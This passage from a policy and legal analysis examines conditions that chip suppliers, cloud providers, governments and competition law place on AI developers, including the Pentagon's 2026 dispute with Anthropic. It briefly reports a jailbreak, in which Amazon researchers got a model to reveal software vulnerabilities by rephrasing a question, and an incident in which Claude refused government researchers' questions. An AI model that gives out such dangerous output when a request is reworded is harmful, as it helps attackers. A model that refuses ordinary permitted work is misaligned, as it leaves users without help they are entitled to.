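The argument is more persuasive as a warning to regulators. If a regulator capped the price in the compute example at $55 million, the supplier would still prefer this developer to its other customers, and the developer would save money. If the cap were $45 million, the supplier would sell to another customer, and the developer would have to use its worse alternative.

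### A large developer with several suppliers

These ideas suggest some practical tests for a term that looks exploitative:

- Compare it with what suppliers offer when they have to compete for the customer.
- Compare it with what the developer could have got before it committed itself.
- Find out what happens if the developer refuses. If it would lose something it is entitled to, the supplier is making a threat.
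- Find out whether the supplier gains. A condition that brings the supplier nothing may be foolish or arbitrary, but it is not exploitation.

Anthropic is the easiest developer to test because its finances are public. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Its revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its compute spending therefore grew much more slowly than its revenue, which suggests that its suppliers could not take most of the value of their chips.

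This is good evidence about past contracts but weaker evidence about future ones. Anthropic had bought much of that compute well in advance, before anyone knew how much it would earn. It already pays more per unit for compute it buys at short notice. The contracts it signs in 2027 will be better evidence of how much its suppliers can charge now that they have seen its accounts.

If anything, the 85% margin suggests that Anthropic has market power of its own, though it probably overstates that power. In the seller's formula, the margin implies an elasticity of only about 1.2. But Anthropic was short of compute, so serving one customer often left less for another or for research, and the true marginal cost was higher than the accounts show.

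Anthropic's large cash reserves also help it resist exploitative terms, because it can pay for a second supplier or a long lawsuit. Its suppliers' terms could still be unfair, since most of the cash came from investors and a rich company can also be overcharged. But overcharging a rich company is less serious than overcharging one that might close as a result.

Anthropic's suppliers have a financial interest in its success. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC all bought shares alongside the public sale. But these shareholdings give Anthropic only limited protection against exploitative terms. If Google, which has a 13.4% stake, overcharged Anthropic by $1 billion, it would lose roughly $134 million as a shareholder and keep the other $866 million. Suppliers' fear of losing a customer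 that has promised to spend over $100 billion probably protects Anthropic much more.

Tom's Hardware's list of Anthropic's contracts shows that Anthropic can end its deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, if they miss certain delivery targets. It can leave Google or Amazon only after a material breach that they fail to fix. The difference might reflect the larger companies' greater bargaining power, but Anthropic also had more reason to insist on a way out of its deals with newer companies, which are more likely to deliver late.

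The best evidence that suppliers may be exploiting Anthropic is the fees they charge for selling Claude. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of the Claude sales they handled in 2025. In the first half of 2026, they and Microsoft handled about $7.8 billion of sales. Hindustan Times reports that fees to sales partners, a group that includes these three, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of that went to the three cloud providers, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, about twice the 2025 share.

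The true figure could be well below 35 cents, because other partners received some of the fees. The providers may also have done more to earn their share, for example by finding new customers. Anthropic makes about half of its sales without these providers, which should limit what they can charge. Still, a doubling would deserve an explanation, and an investigator could compare these fees with what the same providers charge other software companies.

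On balance, Anthropic's suppliers do not seem to have exploited it through the price of compute so far, though the same may not be true of smaller developers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook's Rolfes says Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it has spread its compute across so many providers.

### A start-up living on cloud credits

Cloud providers give many start-ups credits, which pay for computing until they run out. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes how these credits can trap a young company. The company builds its software with the provider's tools and moves its data in for free. When it wants to leave, it discovers that moving the data out can cost thousands of dollars.

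The essay argues for regulation, and some of its claims need qualifying. It says the FTC found large providers favouring companies they had invested in when chips were scarce, but the FTC staff listed this only as a possible harm. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also said in early 2024 that they would waive the transfer fee for customers who leave completely. The fee can still matter to a start-up that wants to use two clouds at once, but rewriting software is probably the larger obstacle.

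Whether credits are exploitative depends largely on how their value compares with the cost of leaving the provider later. Suppose a start-up receives $100,000 of credits, and leaving would later cost it $60,000. The provider can overcharge the start-up by up to $60,000 in total before it leaves, so the start-up still ends up at least $40,000 ahead. But if the start-up grows quickly, so do its software and data, and leaving might cost $600,000. The credits would then offset only a sixth of the amount the provider could overcharge.

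Competition for new customers gives start-ups some protection. If several providers expect to earn $60,000 from each start-up they lock in, they should offer larger and larger credits until most of that money goes back to the start-ups. Published prices also help, because a provider that raises them to earn more from existing customers will also deter new ones. But large customers can negotiate discounts, so a provider could raise its published prices and lose few large customers.

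This protection works only if founders can estimate what leaving will cost, and many can't. They don't know whether the company will survive, let alone how much data it will have in three years. Under Wertheimer's standard, a provider that profits from this ignorance is taking unfair advantage, even though the credits may have kept the company alive. Banning credits would leave start-ups worse off. It would be better to require providers to state the cost of leaving in advance and to let customers export their data in a form other clouds can use.

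### A safety clause that the supplier interprets alone

A fixed price protects a developer from hold-up only if the supplier can't easily leave, and a vague safety clause can give the supplier a way out. Suppose the contract in the earlier example fixes the price at $60 million, and the developer has already adapted its software. The developer keeps $40 million if the service continues and only $5 million if it ends. The supplier now says that the developer has broken the safety clause, but that it might overlook this for a higher price. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplier will leave and a court will allow it, it should pay up to $10.5 million to settle, which is 30% of the $35 million it would lose.

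In normal times the supplier might be bluffing when it threatens to leave, because it would give up $60 million from this developer to earn $50 million elsewhere. But if a shortage has raised the going rate to $80 million, it would earn more by leaving. The clause is therefore most open to abuse when compute is scarce, which is also when the developer would struggle most to find another supplier.

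Nozick's distinction between threats and offers does not help much when the supplier alone decides what counts as a breach, because outsiders will struggle to tell whether the breach is real. If it is, suspending the developer's service is what both sides agreed to, but if the supplier has invented it, the supplier's demand is a threat.

Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiters must believe, or have good reason to believe, that their gain wrongs the other side. On this view, a supplier that honestly and reasonably misreads a clause treats the developer unfairly but does not exploit it. This requirement is plausible as ethics, but it would be useless in a contract because a supplier can always claim to have acted sincerely.

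It is more practical to look at what the supplier asks for. Another month of testing costs the developer money but brings the supplier little, unless the supplier has a competing model. A higher price, a promise of exclusivity or access to the developer's research would benefit the supplier without making the model safer. If SpaceX acted on Musk's statement about harm to humanity, its demands would be better evidence of its motives than anything it said about safety.

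A contract could remove most of the temptation. An outside evaluator would decide whether the developer had broken the safety condition, and the supplier could ask only for tests, repairs or a suspension. It could not accept money or better commercial terms in return for overlooking a breach. If it suspended the service and rented the chips to somebody else for more, it would have to give the extra income to charity. Few suppliers would volunteer for this, because they would have to enforce the condition without profiting from it. But if a supplier did agree, the developer would have good reason to believe that the supplier really cared about safety.

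## What changes when a government sets the condition?

Unlike a private supplier, a government can make it a crime to break a condition and can apply the condition to companies that never signed an agreement. Governments mostly attach conditions to three things that AI developers and their suppliers want: permission to export chips, public spending, and computing time on state-funded machines.

### Export licences

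The US has most of the power over chip exports because American companies design most AI chips. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone ships certain chips to certain countries. These have included China since 2022 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia since 2023. The exporter describes the buyer and the intended use, and the department can then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions.

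Breaking a licence condition is illegal. The fine can be twice the value of the transaction, or $2 billion on a $1 billion shipment, and deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. The government loses very little by fining an exporter, so its threat is more believable than a cloud provider's threat to cut off a customer, as long as officials can find out about the breach.

Under American pressure, the Emirati technology group G42 sold its shares in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the two companies signed a security agreement that the US and UAE governments had helped negotiate. When the Commerce Department later licensed Microsoft to send chips to a data centre in the UAE, it reportedly required Microsoft to keep out anyone working for a China-based organisation. G42 made its most visible concessions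 before it received the chips, when the US had the most leverage.

In January 2025 President Biden's administration issued a much broader rule that limited chip exports to most of the world and set security standards for large data centres abroad. President Trump's administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply, and negotiated with individual countries instead. That month, the US and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. American companies would reportedly get about 80% of the chips sent to the UAE, and G42 the rest. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the US at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

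These terms mix two purposes. Rules about who may enter a data centre or use its chips are meant to keep computing power away from China, but a promise to invest in the US does nothing for security. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that smuggling from such sites would be easy to detect because an inspector could visit and count the server racks. A count would reveal missing racks, but it might miss dummy chips inside them and would not show who was using the site's chips over the internet.

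### A share of the revenue from China

The US has also charged for permission to export. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%.

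This looks a lot like hold-up, because Nvidia had already spent heavily on a chip with only one large market. The arrangement was also legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids fees for licence applications. But Nvidia was unlikely to sue over a deal that let it sell the chips.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule for the more powerful H200 and similar chips, under which it would review export applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. An independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and a company's shipments to China could not exceed half its sales of the product to American customers. The exporter also had to certify that American buyers would not face a shortage, and the buyer had to have adequate security and rule out military use. The administration collected its share, now 25%,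 through a tariff when the chips entered the US on their way to China.

A revenue share gives the government a reason to approve more sales, which conflicts with the purpose of the controls. If selling $10 billion of chips to China is too dangerous, giving the US Treasury $2.5 billion of the revenue does not remove the danger. The conditions also depend on Chinese demand for the chips. After the August deal, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers such as Huawei.

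### Do exporters and buyers comply?

The evidence on compliance is mixed. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, which suggests that many buyers ignored the rules. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up one network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. But Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought far more chips without the controls.

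Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which is often legal because the controls mainly cover shipping chips, not using them remotely. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives that held data for training AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. A licence can already restrict who uses a particular data centre, but somebody has to check the customers' identities, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in another country.

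### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI can set conditions like any other large customer. In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used this power to try to remove a developer's own safety conditions.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce these terms.

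In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people, and that surveillance law predated AI's ability to analyse information about millions of people. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

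On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on those terms. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

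After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, giving some six months to make the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

### What the designation forbade

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement could have cut off most of Anthropic's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and renting chips to Anthropic is commercial activity, so they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

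The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower. It barred Anthropic's products from certain Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft reached much the same conclusion. Google said it could still work with Anthropic on other projects, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*. The three companies kept selling Claude through the services listed in The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. They could also keep renting chips to Anthropic and holding its shares.

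The ban's scope is still partly unclear. A contractor cannot use Claude to perform a covered contract, but *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, written by lawyers in National Law Review, asks whether this includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. It predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that the defence company Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any one AI supplier.

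The announcement did some harm even without legal force. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two laws and two rulings

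Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Lin found that an open disagreement about contract terms was not sabotage. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an official who was also negotiating with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business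 with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the measures violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and that the government should have given it a chance to respond first.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under FASCSA. In April it refused to suspend the designation, giving weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

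Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the judges in Washington partly relied on. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The government feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The California record makes both incidents look less serious. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin also described an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned an operation, but Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

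The two rulings disagree more about why the government acted than about the law. The Washington judges did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252, because FASCSA is worded differently. But Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the Washington majority saw a contract dispute and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of such statements.

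Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because it follows words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. The lawyers in National Law Review make a similar point about a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Under a broader reading of "manipulate", a cloud provider that reserved the right to suspend a dangerous model might also be a supply-chain risk.

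The FASCSA designation therefore remains in force, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

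### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Supporters of the government argue that elected leaders should decide how to fight wars. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and because a commander needs to know that a tool will work. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested at one meeting that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which would work poorly in a battle.

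But the argument mainly supports buying from another company, which Anthropic accepted and Lin's ruling allows. It is a much weaker justification for punishing Anthropic afterwards. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

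In other cases, suppliers use a developer's dependence to impose conditions on it. Here, Anthropic was the supplier and had imposed the safety condition, and its customer, the Pentagon, tried to use its buying power to remove it. But the Pentagon was not an especially powerful buyer. Its agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, which Anthropic could easily do without. The threat became serious only when Hegseth tried to control what other companies did with Anthropic. An ordinary customer has no such power and couldn't, for example, order Amazon to stop supplying Anthropic.

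The threat did not make Anthropic comply. Anthropic had many other customers, doubted that the wider ban was legal, and would have damaged its reputation by giving in. A smaller developer that sold mostly to the military might well have agreed. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic fairly easily because other developers agreed to terms that the Pentagon found acceptable. One company's safety condition therefore gives limited protection if its competitors are willing to sell without it.

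### Conditions on public compute

Governments also give researchers and companies time on public supercomputers. The terms mostly concern who may apply and what they must share:

- The US Department of Energy generally charges nothing for work that users intend to publish, but charges companies the full cost if they keep the results secret. The National AI Research Resource pilot, a separate American programme, mainly serves researchers and teachers based in the US.
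- The UK's AI Research Resource awards time to British researchers and some companies. For companies, free time generally counts as a subsidy, which British law limits. The government also promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access.
- The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, gives start-ups and smaller companies free access if they are based in a participating country. In 2024 four start-ups won a total of 8 million hours of chip time in an EU competition. They had to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings.

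Requirements to publish can help outsiders examine a model, but they are not the same as safety tests. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download could increase risk, because its developer cannot take it back.

A public programme could easily require an evaluator's report before it granted more computing time, but the developers of the most capable models do not need public computers. The UK's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a fortieth of the number in the data centre that Anthropic first rented from SpaceX. The 8 million hours in the EU competition are about 6% of the chip time in Heim and colleagues' example of a 10^26-operation training run. Conditions on public compute can influence start-ups and universities, and priority access can help safety researchers, but they give governments almost no leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI.

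### Law, appeals and politics

A private supplier can ask for almost anything the law does not forbid, but an official needs legal authority, and Hegseth had none for the wider ban. That requirement protects developers only if somebody sues. Nvidia had little reason to challenge the revenue share, and even Anthropic's suppliers might have obeyed Hegseth quietly to keep their military contracts. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce such an order by denying future work to contractors that disobeyed.

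Developers also have better ways to challenge a government's decision than a company's. Anthropic won a temporary order in California within 17 days, and the government had to publish its reasons. SpaceX could end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without giving reasons, and Anthropic would probably have no case. But challenges to a government can be slow. Nine months after Hegseth's designation, contractors still could not use Claude in covered Pentagon work.

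A government can favour the companies it buys from, or act on information from a developer's rival, even though it may seem more neutral than Amazon or Google because it does not sell a competing model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that Amazon's researchers had found they could get Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken the finding to the White House.

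Amazon may have acted only out of concern, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first, but it also competes with Anthropic. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too. Whether or not they were serious, Amazon apparently helped persuade a government to stop Anthropic from selling a model, which Amazon, as a supplier, could not legally do itself.

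The biggest disadvantage of state conditions is probably that governments can use them politically. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to drop it, which makes it hard to believe that only technical concerns mattered. The same supply-chain powers can serve less contentious purposes. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, describe new federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as another sign that these powers are becoming more important.

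Governments could reduce this risk by publishing the test a model has to pass, applying it to every developer, and letting an independent body judge the results. Officials would lose some of their freedom to react to a new danger, but an emergency power to block a model for perhaps 30 days would preserve much of it. After that, the government would have to convince a court to keep the block in place.

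## What does competition law allow suppliers to demand, alone or together?

Competition law limits the conditions that private suppliers can set. American law mainly stops a powerful company from shutting out its competitors. European law also stops it from imposing unfair terms on its customers. Both are much stricter when several suppliers agree on a condition than when one adopts it alone.

### A single supplier in the US

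Most American cases rely on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 bans companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding competitors. The Clayton Act of 1914 adds stricter rules on bundling and exclusivity, but only for goods. Those rules could cover the chips Nvidia sells, but probably not the computing time Amazon rents out, which is a service.

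The leading case on bundling is *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans made its surgery patients use one firm of anaesthetists, and an anaesthetist it had turned away sued. Under the Supreme Court's test, bundling is automatically illegal if it has four elements:

- The seller offers two separate products, meaning that enough customers would like to buy them from different companies.
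- The seller makes customers who want the first product take the second.
- The seller has market power over the first product.
- The bundle affects a substantial amount of trade in the second product.

The hospital won because it lacked market power, as about 70% of local patients went elsewhere. Nvidia, whose designs provide about two thirds of the world's AI compute, could not easily make that argument. A harder question for the Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia is whether offering customers extra chips amounts to making them take the networking gear. Even if one element is missing, a court can still condemn a bundle under the "rule of reason" if it harms competition more than it helps it.

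The main test for exclusivity comes from *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), which held that an exclusive contract breaks the law only if it closes off a substantial share of the market. A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years, and the supplier tried to escape by arguing that the contract was illegal. The Supreme Court upheld the contract because it covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market. Lower courts usually take a substantial share to mean at least 30% or 40%, and they are more suspicious of contracts that are long and hard to leave.

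A case about OpenAI's restrictions on Cerebras would therefore depend largely on how the court defined the market. Cerebras provides a tiny fraction of all AI compute, so in a market that broad, the restrictions look as harmless as the coal contract. If the court treated very fast chips as a separate market, Cerebras's share could be large enough for the restrictions to harm competition.

American companies, even monopolists, can generally choose whom they deal with. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the joint ticket and then refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up sales for no apparent reason except to hurt a competitor.

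*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) kept this exception narrow. Verizon had allegedly given poor service to competitors that needed its telephone network, but it dealt with them only because a statute required it to. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of what the Sherman Act covers.

If Google cut Anthropic off, Anthropic could show years of voluntary dealing, as in *Aspen*. But in a chip shortage Google could rent the same chips to another customer the next day and lose nothing, so Anthropic would struggle to prove that Google had sacrificed any profit. Its case would be much stronger if Google left the chips idle, and also stronger if Google had offered to keep supplying Anthropic on condition that it stopped using Amazon. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, that had imposed a similar condition by refusing advertisements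 from businesses that also advertised on the local radio station.

High prices alone are lawful. The Court explained in *Trinko* that the chance to charge monopoly prices encourages companies to take risks and innovate. Judges are also badly placed to decide what price is fair. So a company that won its monopoly by making the best chip can charge whatever customers will pay. Competition law also allows most other exploitative terms, so a developer that faces hold-up mid-contract would usually have to sue for breach of contract.

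State law may go further. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that California has passed a ban on unlawful monopolization and monopsonization, which takes effect in 2027. The ban gives enforcers another basis for cases against powerful buyers as well as sellers.

### Unfair terms in the EU

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Like American law, it covers the exclusion of competitors. But Article 102(a) also bans unfair prices and "other unfair trading conditions", so a customer can have a case even if the supplier has not excluded any competitors.

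Article 102 of the EU Treaty restricts a supplier's conditions only if the supplier is dominant. The *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) set out how the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, assesses dominance in cases about exclusion. A lasting market share of 50% or more is normally enough to establish dominance, while a share below 40% is unlikely to be, according to a summary in Mondaq's *European Commission*.

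The EU guidelines allow for a company with a low market share to be dominant if customers depend on it or its competitors are short of capacity. During a chip shortage, a developer could argue both about Amazon and Microsoft. They have about 30% and 25% of the European cloud market, according to the Commission figures in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, which would otherwise seem too little for dominance. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abuse Of Dominance* notes that buyers can be dominant too, which matters to small chipmakers with one very large customer.

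Three cases show what "unfair" can mean:

- *United Brands* (1978) concerned the price of bananas. The EU's top court held that a price is excessive if it has no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. An authority can compare the price with the seller's costs and, if the gap is too large, decide whether the price is unfair in itself or next to competing products. The Commission lost on this point because it had not worked out what the bananas cost to supply.
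- *SABAM* (1974) concerned a Belgian society that collected royalties for composers. It made members sign over all their present and future rights, and kept those rights for five years after a member left. The court held that a dominant organisation may act abusively if it imposes obligations that its purpose does not strictly require and that unfairly limit members' freedom.
- *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose after Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from other websites and apps without proper consent. The court held that a competition authority can take a breach of data protection law into account when deciding whether a company has abused its dominance.

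Excessive pricing of compute would be hard to prove. An authority would have to decide how much of a data centre's cost belongs to each hour of each chip, and comparing providers' prices proves little in a shortage. A developer could more easily use *SABAM* to challenge a demand for far more than the provider needed, such as its complete training methods to check one test result. If the provider also demanded customers' personal data in breach of privacy law, *Meta* would help the developer.

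But developers can't be sure how the Commission would treat such terms, because its new guidelines cover only exclusion. Mondaq's *EU Commission’s Final Article 102 Guidelines On Unilateral Conduct* calls the lack of real guidance on exploitation unfortunate. In December 2025 Linsey McCallum, a senior Commission official, described a "pivot" towards pursuing both kinds of abuse, according to JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance*.

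### One safety condition under both systems

Suppose a cloud provider that also builds AI models requires every developer renting more than 50,000 chips to get a report from a qualified outside evaluator before releasing a new model. If a developer releases a model without a report, the provider suspends a tenth of that developer's service until the report arrives.

In the US, the provider would almost certainly win an antitrust case over this condition. It isn't bundling, because the developer can hire any qualified evaluator and the provider earns nothing from the choice. It isn't exclusivity either, because the developer can still use other clouds. The suspension is a small refusal to deal, but it has an obvious purpose other than hurting a competitor.

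In the EU, the provider would also win if it wasn't dominant. If it was dominant, the Commission could examine whether the suspension was longer or larger than safety required, and whether the provider made its own models pass the same test. The guidelines treat self-preferencing, where a dominant company favours its own products, as a separate kind of exclusion.

Small changes to the condition would matter a great deal:

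| Version of the condition | US law | EU law, if the provider is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Any qualified evaluator, with the same rule for the provider's own models | Almost certainly lawful | Probably lawful if the penalty is proportionate |
| The developer must buy the report from the provider's own testing business | Illegal bundling if the provider has market power and enough testing business is at stake | Probably an abuse, because an outside report would do |
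| The provider's own models are exempt | Usually lawful, unless it helps the provider gain or keep a monopoly | Probably an abuse if it can shut out competing developers |
| The developer can skip the report by paying 20% more | Usually lawful | Hard to defend, because the payment makes nothing safer |

The systems differ most in the last row. American law would mostly leave the developer to protect itself when it signed the contract, whereas European law might give it a remedy afterwards.

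### Is safety a defence?

In the US, whether a company can use safety to justify restricting competition depends on what it means by safety. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price for new work. The society defended the rule by arguing that low bids would lead to careless designs and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

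This is a serious obstacle for AI companies that want to slow down together, since their main argument is that competition itself makes AI dangerous. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) added that competition agencies lack the expertise to balance safety against competition. If they tried, they might soon be weighing other political goals too.

A company has a better argument if its rule improves competition. Customers may buy more AI if they can compare results from a standard test, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. The court will still consider whether a less restrictive rule would work. In 1936, IBM argued that customers leasing its tabulating machines had to use IBM's punched cards because bad cards would jam the machines. The Supreme Court pointed out that IBM could tell customers what kind of card worked. A cloud provider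 worried about poor safety tests could likewise publish a standard for them instead of requiring customers to buy its own tests.

The *Engineers* rule works less well for AI than for buildings. Someone who commissions an office block has good reason to avoid an engineer whose buildings are unsafe. If an AI model shuts down a hospital in another country, the victims are not the developer's customers, so they cannot respond by switching to another developer. Competition for customers therefore gives them little protection. This is mainly a reason for Congress to pass a safety law rather than for companies to write their own rules.

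EU courts have been more willing to consider public purposes. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar association rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the association could reasonably think that lawyers' independence required it. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to the anti-doping rules under which two long-distance swimmers had been banned. Under these rulings, a restriction could escape Article 101's prohibition on anticompetitive agreements if it served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary.

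The court limited this exception in two rulings on 21 December 2023. In *European Superleague*, football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, required new competitions to get their approval. In *International Skating Union*, skaters risked severe bans if they entered events the union had not authorised. The court held that the *Wouters* exception doesn't cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Companies can still defend such agreements under the treaty's general exemption, but they must prove that the restriction brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, is no stricter than necessary, and does not eliminate competition.

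FIFA and UEFA organised competitions and also decided who else could organise them. The court said that such a power must be governed by criteria that are clear, objective, proportionate and the same for everyone. Amazon and Google are in a similar position when they build AI models and also decide which other developers get chips.

An older case is even less helpful to a dominant supplier. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, citing safety concerns. An EU court ruled in 1991 that a dominant company should not act on its own to remove products it considers dangerous. Hilti could have reported its concerns to the British authorities but had not. A cloud provider could answer that it controls only what happens on its own machines and that no authority yet tests most AI models before release, but that answer will weaken as governments set up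 AI regulators.

The 2026 guidelines may help suppliers a little. Dechert's *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted* (2026) reports that they recognise resilience as a possible benefit and, in some circumstances, count benefits outside the affected market. But the benefits must be verifiable. Suppose audits cost ten developers $50 million each and lower the chance of a $500 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. The audits would be worthwhile, since they would cost $500 million in total and save $1 billion on average, but nobody could prove the 0.2 figure to a court.

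### Why a shared condition binds harder

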